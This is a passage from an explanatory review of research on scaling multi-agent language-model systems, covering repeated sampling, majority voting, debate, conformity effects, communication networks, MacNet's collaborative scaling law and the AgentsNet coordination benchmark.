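with two constants estimated from the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% after five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. The formula fitted the formal proofs less well. With b below zero it also implies that coverage always approaches 100% eventually, but the eight models in the Pythia family solved no programming problems at all in 10,000 attempts.

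Brown and colleagues tested how much of this coverage a team could turn into correct final answers. They chose answers to the maths word problems in three ways: a plain vote, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, with Llama-3-8B, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. A plain vote cannot pick out a rare correct answer, and although the reward model could in principle, it usually didn't.

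Some of that coverage could have come from lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found it sound in 96. Even on problems the model rarely solved, most of the correct answers had valid reasoning, which a better judge could have used to identify them.

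### What an automatic checker changes

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, the team can submit any attempt that passes, and its accuracy equals its coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The proof checker in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, comes close to this because it verifies every step. Automatic checking also makes cheap models more useful. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.7% for $51.

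Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, although removing those problems hardly changed their results. In the programming set, they ran known correct solutions to 122 problems, and for 35 of those problems the tests rejected at least one correct solution. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts. A developer with a new bug may have no such tests, and would then have to write them or read through the attempts.

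Wrongly accepted attempts are a particular problem when correct ones are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct and the tests accept all of them, along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted attempts are wrong. Drawing more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

Another way to improve a vote is to make the agents less alike. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, formed teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral). The agents could have the same model or different ones, and the same prompt or different personas, such as "an expert mathematician" and "a careful logician". Over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, the voting results were:

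| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The paper's main finding, shown in the last row, is that two different agents do slightly better than sixteen identical ones. But two voters form a majority only when they agree. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the pair's expected accuracy is the chance that both are right plus half the chance that exactly one is. This equals the average of their individual accuracies, however different their mistakes are. The two-agent result therefore probably reflects which models and personas were in the pair, or a tie-breaking rule that favoured the better agent.

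The larger mixed teams are better evidence that diversity helps, because different mistakes can cancel out when there are three or more voters. But these teams were compared with the average of three single-model teams, so sixteen copies of the best model might have done as well. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixed teams beat copies of one model on arithmetic but did much worse on MMLU-Hard.

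Yang and colleagues' single-agent figures are also hard to compare with their team figures. On GSM8K they report 50.8% for one agent and 86.5% for a vote of two agents with the same persona. If each agent is right 50.8% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts would be right only about 76% of the time, so voting alone cannot explain the increase.

They explain the plateau with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z everything the agents write. The information that the agents' output adds about the answer cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains after reading the question:

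I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X).

The bound is valid but not very informative about team size, because it applies equally to any number of agents. It is also poorly suited to maths. A well-posed maths problem determines its own answer, so for an ideal reader H(Y | X) is zero and no agent can add information. A real model is limited by its ability to work out the answer, which H(Y | X) doesn't measure.

A second result does depend on the team. If the agents' output contains K "effective channels", or sources of non-redundant evidence, and each has a probability α of supplying a missing piece, then at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty remains. This bound has the same form as the coverage formula and predicts large early gains followed by ever smaller ones. It assumes that the channels find evidence independently and that more evidence never misleads, so it cannot represent questions on which extra votes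 make a wrong answer more likely.

K can't be observed directly, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from how much the agents' texts differ in meaning. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the estimate for voting teams rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for fully mixed ones, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. However, teams with different personas had a higher estimate than teams with different models (1.35 against 1.25) but lower accuracy (81.5% against 83.8%), so the estimate partly reflects differences in style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it measures variety in meaning rather than useful information, and that their results may not extend to larger models or to agents with tools. Performance levelled off at about four agents for teams of identical agents and about eight for mixed teams.

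Giving the agents different evidence can make a vote worse, because voting combines their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice among four candidates. Every copy saw all four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. A vote of five was correct 7.7% of the time and a vote of 30 only 1.0%, while a single agent that saw all the evidence was correct 92.5% of the time.

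### Voting with newer models

The early experiments used models that are weak by today's standards, and GSM8K leaves little room for improvement once a model scores above 95%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with modern models, the gains from voting levelled off early and accuracy sometimes fell at high sample counts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites Costello and colleagues, who similarly found that voting helped less as training improved a model's single answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 72 combinations of study, model and test from five published studies. On average, sampling several answers beat one greedy answer by 3.6 points, far less than the 17.9 points PaLM gained on GSM8K in 2022.

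The gain is still large on some harder tests. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) gives results for several reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two of them, each with 32 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Test | Model | One answer | Vote of 6 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | s1.1-32B | 44.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
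| AIME 2025 | SSFT-32B | 58.1% | 73.9% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | s1.1-32B | 92.2% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| MATH-500 | SSFT-32B | 90.0% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | s1.1-32B | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | SSFT-32B | 60.4% | 63.1% | 61.6% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, but gains of 19 and 29 points are too large to come from one or two questions. On MATH-500, six votes already give nearly all of the possible gain, because the models were right at least 90% of the time on their own. GPQA Diamond is more informative, since the models got almost 40% of the questions wrong and voting still barely helped. The answer format probably matters, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely, while wrong answers on GPQA are limited to three options.

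Reasoning may also make a model's mistakes more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that going from one sample to eight appeared to help models without reasoning three times as much as models with it. Reasoning concentrated errors on fewer different answers, which hurts a vote, but it also cut the number of problems where this mattered by a factor of 2.7. The evidence that concentration reduced the gain from voting was weak (p = 0.10), so the gain may be smaller largely because reasoning models make fewer mistakes.

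Where voting still helps, token use rises faster than accuracy as agents are added. *EMS* (2026) tested a system that stops asking agents once a majority is certain. On GPQA, increasing the number of agents from 9 to 13 raised accuracy by 1.52% and token use by 29.9%. Still, voting can make better use of extra computation than a single agent can. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared voting over independent answers with repeatedly asking a model to reconsider its previous answer. Voting did better on AIME 2025, especially with Qwen3 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

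A developer would save money by voting only on the problems where it helps, but those problems are hard to identify in advance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems it examined. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token predicted which problems these were. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, which looks the same in the samples as a consistently right answer. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested seven such schemes in 280 combinations of method, test and model, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

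## Experiments on agents that debate

Agents that debate can correct one another, unlike agents that only vote. Debate may help an agent notice a mistake that it missed alone, but it may also lead the agent to adopt another agent's mistake.

### A debate about one sum

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) described a procedure that many later studies adopted. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-3.5.

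In one example, three agents try to calculate 3 + 7·9 + 19 − 21·18, which is −293. In the first round, they work alone and answer 378, −351 and −357, all wrong. The harness then sends each agent the other two agents' responses and asks it to use them carefully as advice and give an updated answer. In the second round, the agents answer −293, −293 and 19, and the harness returns the most common answer, −293.

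A vote on the first-round answers would have failed, because no agent had given the right one. The published example leaves out the agents' reasoning, but 378 is 21·18, so one agent may have computed the last product correctly and reported it as the whole answer. An agent that reads another's reasoning can reuse a correct step even if the final answer is wrong. A further test by Du and colleagues supports this. Debate scored 71.1% on MMLU when agents shared their reasoning, but only 63.0%, about the same as one agent alone, when they shared just their final answers.

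### What the first experiments found

Du and colleagues compared a two-round debate among three agents with a single agent and with a vote among six agents, which takes the same number of model calls as the debate.

| Test | One agent | Vote of six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
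| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 36.0% | 45.2% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | no vote possible | 73.8% |

On a sixth task, choosing good chess moves, the three methods ranked in the same order. The results in the first four rows each come from only 100 questions, so a four-point lead over voting could easily be chance. The GSM8K result is more convincing because the comparison was repeated on three sets of 100 problems. Debate won on all three, averaging 83.3% against 77.7% for voting.

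The debate still used more tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, three agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as nine separate answers if an answer makes up half of a call's tokens.

On arithmetic, accuracy rose with every agent and every round that Du and colleagues added. They also ran ten agents for two rounds against a vote of 50:

| Test | Three debaters | Ten debaters | Six voters | 50 voters |
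|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.8% | 96.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 85.0% | 89.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 71.1% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Adding debaters helped on the same tests as adding voters, and neither helped on MMLU. In these experiments, debate seems to have raised the plateau by about four points without changing the number of agents at which it began.

### Debate against a plain vote

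Later comparisons were less favourable. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, the study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, ran five agents on seven tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vote on first answers needed five model calls, while a debate with two rounds of revision needed fifteen. (Du and colleagues count the first answers as a round. Choi and colleagues don't.)

| Method | Qwen, average | Llama, average |
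|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds of revision | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds of revision | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote beat the debate with a third of the calls, which is strong evidence against the standard form of debate. But almost all of the vote's lead over two rounds of debate comes from the two maths tests. On the other five, which cover medicine, logic and everyday situations, the vote averaged 67.6% across both models and the debate 67.5%. Discussion did harm in maths, most of all in simple arithmetic with Qwen, where one agent scored 81.4% and the vote 99%, but the debate scored 76% after two rounds of revision and 67% after three.

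This is the reverse of what Du and colleagues found on arithmetic, and nobody has shown why. The two studies used different models, and their scoring programs may also have read answers differently. When Choi and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single agent scored 75.7%, well below the 87.1% of the 7-billion version. A larger model should not be worse at school maths, so the scoring program may have failed to read some correct answers. A vote or a second round can hide such failures. In that test the vote scored 94.3% and the debate 94.0%.

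Other researchers have also failed to find a reliable advantage. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), by Smit and colleagues, compared several debate systems with self-consistency and related methods, largely on medical questions. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) cites it alongside Wynn and colleagues (2025) and two other studies in which discussion moved agents from right answers to wrong ones or did no better than simpler ways of combining answers. Most debate systems also use three to five times as many tokens as one agent, according to *iMAD* (2025), a paper on predicting when a debate is worth holding.

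Most of this evidence concerns one debate design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on having every agent read every other agent's full text, remember little of earlier rounds and vote at the end. They adopted this design by convention and seldom compared it systematically with others.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain their results by modelling each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After reading a round of answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

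Suppose each of five agents answers by drawing a ball from its own urn of ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer, so each agent is right 60% of the time. Each agent then adds a ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own. On average three of the five are right, which makes nine right balls out of fifteen, or 60% again. In a particular debate the share could rise as high as 11/15 or fall as low as 6/15, but these changes cancel out on average. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

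More generally, let A be the number of balls in an agent's urn and p the share for the right answer. If the agent reads n answers, from agents whose average share for the right answer is q, its expected share afterwards is

E[p_new] = (A·p + n·q) / (A + n).

This equals p when q = p, which holds if the agents start out alike and all read one another's responses. Choi and colleagues prove that when the agents differ, a suitable group-level quantity is a martingale instead.

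The theorem concerns each agent's belief, not the team's final vote, but it suggests how debate can do worse than voting. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer but leaves their average accuracy at 60%, the final vote is right only 60% of the time, because the agents' answers are no longer independent.

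The urn model's weakness is that it leaves out agents' reasons. An agent adds one ball for a right answer with a sound argument, the same as for a wrong answer with a bad argument. An answer that nobody has given can only lose share of the balls. In the debate about the sum, two agents moved to −293 after a round in which nobody had proposed it, which would be luck under the model. The model is also hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that agents gain more from reading reasoning than from reading bare answers.

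Choi and colleagues report that average accuracy in their experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results are probably an exception. After three rounds of revision, the vote was right 67% of the time. Average accuracy could have stayed near 80% only if all five agents were right whenever the vote was right and two of the five were right whenever it was wrong. That is unlikely after three rounds of reading one another's answers, so discussion probably lowered the average too.

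Debate can raise expected accuracy, which a martingale would keep constant, if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested a rule that freezes an agent's answer as soon as it is correct. After five rounds of revision, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9% with this rule, compared with 70.8% in an ordinary debate. Applying the rule requires knowing the correct answers in advance, so the result only shows how much a perfect filter would add. Where a proof checker or a good set of tests exists, it could be used to identify which answers to freeze.

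They also tried two rules that need no answer key. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the second, an agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds, the first averaged 75.2% and the second 75.8%. Both scores are better than ordinary debate's but below the 76.9% from a plain vote before any discussion, so the rules mostly recover accuracy that ordinary debate loses.

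### Teams that speak in turn

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the vote. Its teams consist of one to eight copies of the same model, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents take turns for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then writes the final answer. Without a vote, extra agents can help only through what they add to the conversation.

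The best team size depended on the model. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, overall accuracy was highest with one agent and fell as the team grew. On college physics, Qwen2.5-72B did best with two agents. Llama-3.1-70B did best with four according to one passage of the paper and with seven according to another.

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises and then falls as agents are added, if the model is strong enough. The evidence for the fall is better than the evidence for the rise. With Llama-3.1-70B, going from one agent to eight lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 25.5% in formal logic, from 52.9% to 25.5% in abstract algebra and from 56.9% to 27.5% in computer science. One agent was also best in philosophy, at 94.1%. Accuracy there fell to a low of 60.8% with four agents and rose to 74.5% with eight. The paper's rule applies only to teams that match or beat a single agent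 at two or more sizes, which excludes cases where accuracy falls from the start.

The samples are also small, with 17 questions per subject, each asked three times. The paper's clearest inverted U is for Qwen2.5-72B in abstract algebra, where two agents got 31 of 51 answers right (60.8%), four got 37 (72.5%) and eight got 33 (64.7%).

This last result comes from a control in which Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler, because larger teams produce longer conversations and models often do worse on long inputs. Scores still rose and then fell as teams grew, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause the pattern. Length may still matter, because Qwen's best physics score was 86.3% without the filler and 72.5% with it.

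One transcript shows how a team can lose track of its reasoning. Three agents had to find every zero of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x in arithmetic modulo 5, which only requires trying the numbers 0 to 4. They correctly found that 0 is a zero and 1 is not. Then one agent evaluated a different polynomial at 2, and the others accepted the result. The team never tried 3 or 4 and answered that 0 was the only zero, although 4 is also one. A single agent working through five cases has fewer chances to lose its place. On AIME 2025 competition problems, a single agent reasoning step by step did far better than these teams.

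Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with AutoGen, a framework for agent conversations in which all agents can address one another. The best scores were slightly higher, but accuracy in abstract algebra still fell from 75% with five agents to 50% with six. Such a large drop from adding one agent is probably due in part to the small sample.

### Agents that give in and agents that don't

Debating agents usually end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. In Du and colleagues' experiments, copies of the chat version of Llama 2 7B agreed on every MMLU question after debating but were right on only 47.7%. The version without training on human feedback agreed 74.3% of the time, so the training that makes a model agreeable to users may also make it defer to other agents.

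An agent that abandons a right answer to join a wrong majority doesn't change the outcome of a vote, because the wrong answer was already winning. But it removes the right answer from the set that a judge or checking program could choose from, which lowers coverage. Debate can score lower than a vote on the first answers only if agents abandon right answers that were winning, as they must have done in Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test.

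Pavlova and Tanaka, of NTT Research and Harvard, studied how this happens in a game where they controlled what each agent saw. The agents must name the country a hidden flag belongs to, and each sees only a small piece of the flag. In one test, they gave an agent a piece that fitted only one country and filled its memory with messages naming another. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, went against it more often as the contrary messages accumulated.

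Stubborn agents can also split a large group into opposing camps. In the main experiment, copies of GPT-4o exchanged messages in pairs, and each remembered at most eight messages. Groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to Shaw's article for NTT Research, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined. Small groups often agreed on a wrong country. Large groups rarely did, but they often split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one run with the French flag, four agents didn't have enough evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

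The explanation is mostly a matter of sampling. Suppose 20% of the possible pieces clearly point to the right country and 3% clearly point to a rival. The chance that a group of N includes at least one agent with a misleading piece is 1 − 0.97^N, and the chance that it includes one with a decisive correct piece is 1 − 0.8^N:

| Group size | Has decisive correct evidence | Has misleading evidence |
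|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 39% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 86% |

In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, agents with clear evidence never change their answers, and the rest copy what they hear. In a group of 16, the holdouts will often all be correct, and they gradually persuade everyone else. A group of 64 will usually have both correct and incorrect holdouts, and neither side can persuade the other. This explains why large groups split into camps, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls as groups grow. If undecided agents copied both sides equally readily, the model's average accuracy would keep rising with group size, so Pavlova and Tanaka also have to assume that undecided agents are biased in what they accept.

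They measure accuracy as the average share of agents that name the right country at the end. If the right answer is France and the group splits 60 to 40 in its favour, the group scores 60%, even though a vote would return the right answer. This measure can therefore fall without an equal decline in the group's decisions. Shaw cautions that the peak at 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

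### Mixed models, different information and judges

Defenders of debate argue that the failures come from badly designed debates among identical agents. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the incentives are to blame. Agents that argue opposite sides produce misleading messages to win, and agents that have to reach a consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their protocol instead rewards agents for informative and truthful messages. With pairs of different models, it consistently beat earlier debate protocols on tasks such as finding errors, though that is easier than beating a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

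Limited evidence suggests that mixing different models improves debate. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 school maths problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone 11, and the two together 17. In the flag game, the best groups of eight combined GPT-4o with GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes, since GPT-5.4 more often named countries that its piece of the flag ruled out. Giving copies of one model different personas is a weaker form of mixing. When Choi and colleagues did this, debate scored slightly higher than voting on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but much lower on school maths (80.3% against 93.7%).

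The argument for debate is stronger when agents hold different information, because a vote cannot pool it. In the flag game, agents were more accurate after discussion than before. Pavlova and Tanaka also replaced one agent's piece of a German flag with a more informative one. In one run with eight agents, this raised the share of agents naming Germany from 25% to 100%, because that agent's messages reached everyone else. The average gain over ten runs was 40 percentage points. When they gave better pieces to one-eighth of a group of 128 agents, the gain was only about 17 points, so good evidence spread less effectively in the larger group.

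How well a team with a judge performs depends on which model is the judge. Pavlova and Tanaka tested a manager that saw no part of the flag and decided from the reports of eight observers. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%. In Choi and colleagues' centralised debates, the agent that combined the answers was no stronger than the others, and the team did worse on average than a single agent.

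## How the communication network changes the return to more agents

In most debates, every agent reads every other agent's answer, but other networks are possible. As a team grows, the choice of network determines how much each agent has to read and how long information takes to reach everyone.

### Links, reading and distance

Sixteen agents have 15 links in a chain, where each agent writes only to its neighbours, or in a star, where each of the others writes only to one central agent. If all 16 write to one another, there are 16 · 15 / 2 = 120 links. The table also includes a binary tree, in which each agent has at most two others directly below it, and assumes that linked agents send each other one message per round.

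| Network | Links (16 agents) | Most messages one agent reads per round | Steps to cross the group | Links (100 agents) | Most messages one agent reads per round | Steps to cross the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 15 | 2 | 15 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
| Binary tree | 15 | 3 | 7 | 99 | 3 | 12 |
| Star | 15 | 15 | 2 | 99 | 99 | 2 |
| Full network | 120 | 15 | 1 | 4,950 | 99 | 1 |

In a large group, agents can't both read little and be only a few steps apart. If each agent has at most three links, a message can reach at most 3 agents in the first step, 6 more in the second and 12 more in the third. At that rate, it needs at least six steps to reach everyone in a group of 100.

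A network with fewer links can need more messages. In a chain of 16 agents, information takes 15 rounds to get from one end to the other, which takes 450 messages if every agent writes to its neighbors in every round. The full network needs one round and 240 messages, and the star needs two rounds and 60 messages. But the star only works if the central agent can condense 15 messages into one without dropping anything important. Details are also more likely to be lost over long paths. If each step preserves a detail 95% of the time, the detail survives two steps 90% of the time and 15 steps only 46% of the time.

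More links also make a group stop disagreeing sooner. If each peer that a dissenter reads has a 10% chance of converting it, the conformity formula by Bertalanič and Fortuna predicts that a dissenter in the middle of a chain has a 53% chance of keeping its opinion through three rounds, compared with 1% in a fully connected network of 16 agents. A sparse network therefore preserves more independent opinions, including wrong ones.

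In small teams, the number of links between agents is a poor guide to token use. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams used 285% more tokens than a single agent, while decentralised teams, which had more links, used 263% more.

### How MacNet works

Qian and colleagues built MacNet to test how far a team can grow when its network limits what each agent reads. The network is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every link has a direction and the links never form a loop, so work only moves forward. Each node has an "actor", an agent that produces work, and each link has a "critic", an agent that reviews it.

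Suppose a link runs from actor A to actor B, and A has drafted a program. The critic on the link gives A suggestions for improving the program, then asks B for a better version. Each conversation has up to three exchanges. An actor that receives several drafts first merges them, then passes on its finished draft but not the conversation that led to it.

This last rule makes large networks feasible. In a full network of n actors, the text the final actor has to handle grows in proportion to n, rather than n² as it would with complete conversations. According to Qian and colleagues' formulas, the rule reduces this text by a factor of about 19 with 64 actors.

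MacNet reportedly supports collaboration among more than a thousand agents, but this number includes the critics. The largest full network had 64 actors and 2,016 critics, or 2,080 agents in total. A chain of 64 actors has only 127 agents.

### What MacNet's results show

Qian and colleagues compared six networks of about four actors with a single agent that reasoned step by step, all using GPT-3.5. They tested them on MMLU, HumanEval, SRDD (a set of small software projects), and CommonGen-Hard, which requires coherent text containing a given set of concepts. The last column is calculated from their scores and leaves out MMLU.

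| Arrangement | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average | Average without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 68.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Full network | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
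| Random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

The random network has the best average, and Qian and colleagues conclude that irregular networks outperform regular ones. But this ranking depends heavily on MMLU, where the single agent's score of 35.4% looks too low. *More Agents Is All You Need* reported 59% for one GPT-3.5 agent, and Du and colleagues reported 63.9%. Different questions or prompts may explain some of the gap. Without MMLU, the tree and the star have the highest averages, and the random network falls slightly below the single agent. On HumanEval, the single agent outscored all six networks.

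The comparison between the random and full networks is more convincing. Qian and colleagues made the random networks by deleting links from full ones, and the pruned networks scored higher on all four tests while taking about 52% less time. They suggest that too many incoming drafts overload an actor. They also found that networks in which work branches out did better than the same networks with every link reversed, probably because merging several drafts is harder than improving one.

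At this size, the agents' roles may matter more than the links between them. Removing the role descriptions lowered performance by 3.67% on average. The six networks were only 3.8 points ahead of the single agent on average, so most of that lead would disappear without roles.

### The logistic "collaborative scaling law"

To study growth, Qian and colleagues doubled the number of actors from 1 up to 64. Average quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They describe this with a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of actors N:

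f(N) = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log N − α))).

Here δ is the floor, γ is the total possible gain, α sets the size at which half the gain has arrived, and β sets how sharply quality rises. Writing N₀ for the halfway size, the same curve is

f(N) = δ + γ / (1 + (N₀/N)^β).

With invented values of N₀ = 8 and β = 2, a team of 4 actors gets 20% of the possible gain, 16 get 80%, 32 get 94% and 64 get 98%.

Qian and colleagues recommend about 16 actors and report that performance levels off at around a hundred agents in most networks. That count includes critics, one per link, so a hundred agents could mean about 14 actors in a full network or 50 in a chain. Going from 16 to 64 actors in a full network, the last part of the curve, raises the number of links from 120 to 2,016 and so requires about 17 times as many conversations.

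The proposed explanation is that agents in larger networks discuss more kinds of issue. In software projects, about a dozen kinds came up in networks of up to eight actors, and dozens came up in larger ones. As with coverage, even a rare issue is likely to come up once there are enough conversations. Actors also accepted 93% of the critics' suggestions. Together, these findings explain why more reviewing helps, but a single agent could also find more issues by reviewing its own work repeatedly.

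### Reasons for caution about the law

Qian and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with four adjustable constants to only seven team sizes per network. A logistic curve also always levels off, so a good fit can't show whether quality would stay level or fall beyond 64 actors.

Another problem is that the quality measure averages exam accuracy with composite scores for software and writing, some of which favour longer output. Output was 7.5 times as long with 16 actors as with one. Longer programs and texts may include more of what the task required, but some of the measured improvement may come from length itself.

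The comparison at equal compute is also limited. Qian and colleagues report in a short passage that voting with the same number of model calls improved performance by only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. They don't report a test in which one agent revises its own draft as many times as the network does, which would separate the value of the network from the value of repeated revision.

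MacNet's pattern may not extend to current models that work for hours with tools, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the tasks are short. Kim and colleagues cite another group's finding that collaborative scaling has "no significant universal pattern", although they didn't rerun MacNet. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the larger teams that lost accuracy read the whole conversation, while MacNet's actors read only drafts, so the results may differ partly because the agents passed on different information. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a framework for groups of small models, also describes the evidence on scale as mixed.

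### AgentsNet and problems that need the whole group

MacNet gives agents work that one agent could do alone. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead tests agents on problems from distributed computing, the study of how connected machines coordinate. Each agent knows only its own neighbours, and a run counts as solved only if all the agents' answers fit together.

The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Some had a few heavily connected hubs, some had tight clusters joined by short paths, and some linked agents that were close together on a map. In each round, all agents wrote to their neighbours at the same time. Consensus and leader election ran for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of steps between the two most distant agents. The other tasks ran for four, five or six rounds, depending on group size.

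| Task | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Leader election | Agree on exactly one leader | 89% | 96% | 69% |
| Matching | Form pairs until no two neighbours are both unpaired | 75% | 55% | 36% |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has at least one, with none unnecessary | 73% | 40% | 16% |
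| Colouring | Join groups so that no neighbours share a group | 62% | 58% | 32% |
| Average | | 80% | 70% | 48% |

Scores generally fell as networks grew from 4 agents to 16. Grötschla and colleagues then ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, giving every task 2D + 1 rounds. Performance declined smoothly as the networks grew and was close to zero on all five tasks at 100 agents.

Part of this decline follows from the scoring. If each agent independently made a compatible choice 95% of the time, all 4 agents in a small group would succeed 81% of the time, all 16 would succeed 44% of the time, and all 100 would succeed 0.6% of the time. Partial scores from the smaller networks show how much strict scoring hides. On colouring, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 32% of the problems, but on average 86% of the links joined agents in different groups. (Random choices also do well by this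 measure, so 86% is less impressive than it sounds.)

Still, known algorithms can solve the colouring problem in networks without large hubs in a number of rounds that hardly increases with the number of agents, so the size of the network doesn't make failure inevitable. The agents struggled to agree on such a method and follow it. Some settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling their neighbours.

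Agents also trusted one another too readily. In one vertex cover problem, four copies of o4-mini were all linked to each other, and three of them had agreed on a plan with three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, wrongly announced that all links ran through him and that he should be the only coordinator. Two agents believed him and withdrew. The remaining agent noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan, in which she wasn't a coordinator. This left Jeremy as the only coordinator, so the links between the other three agents had none.

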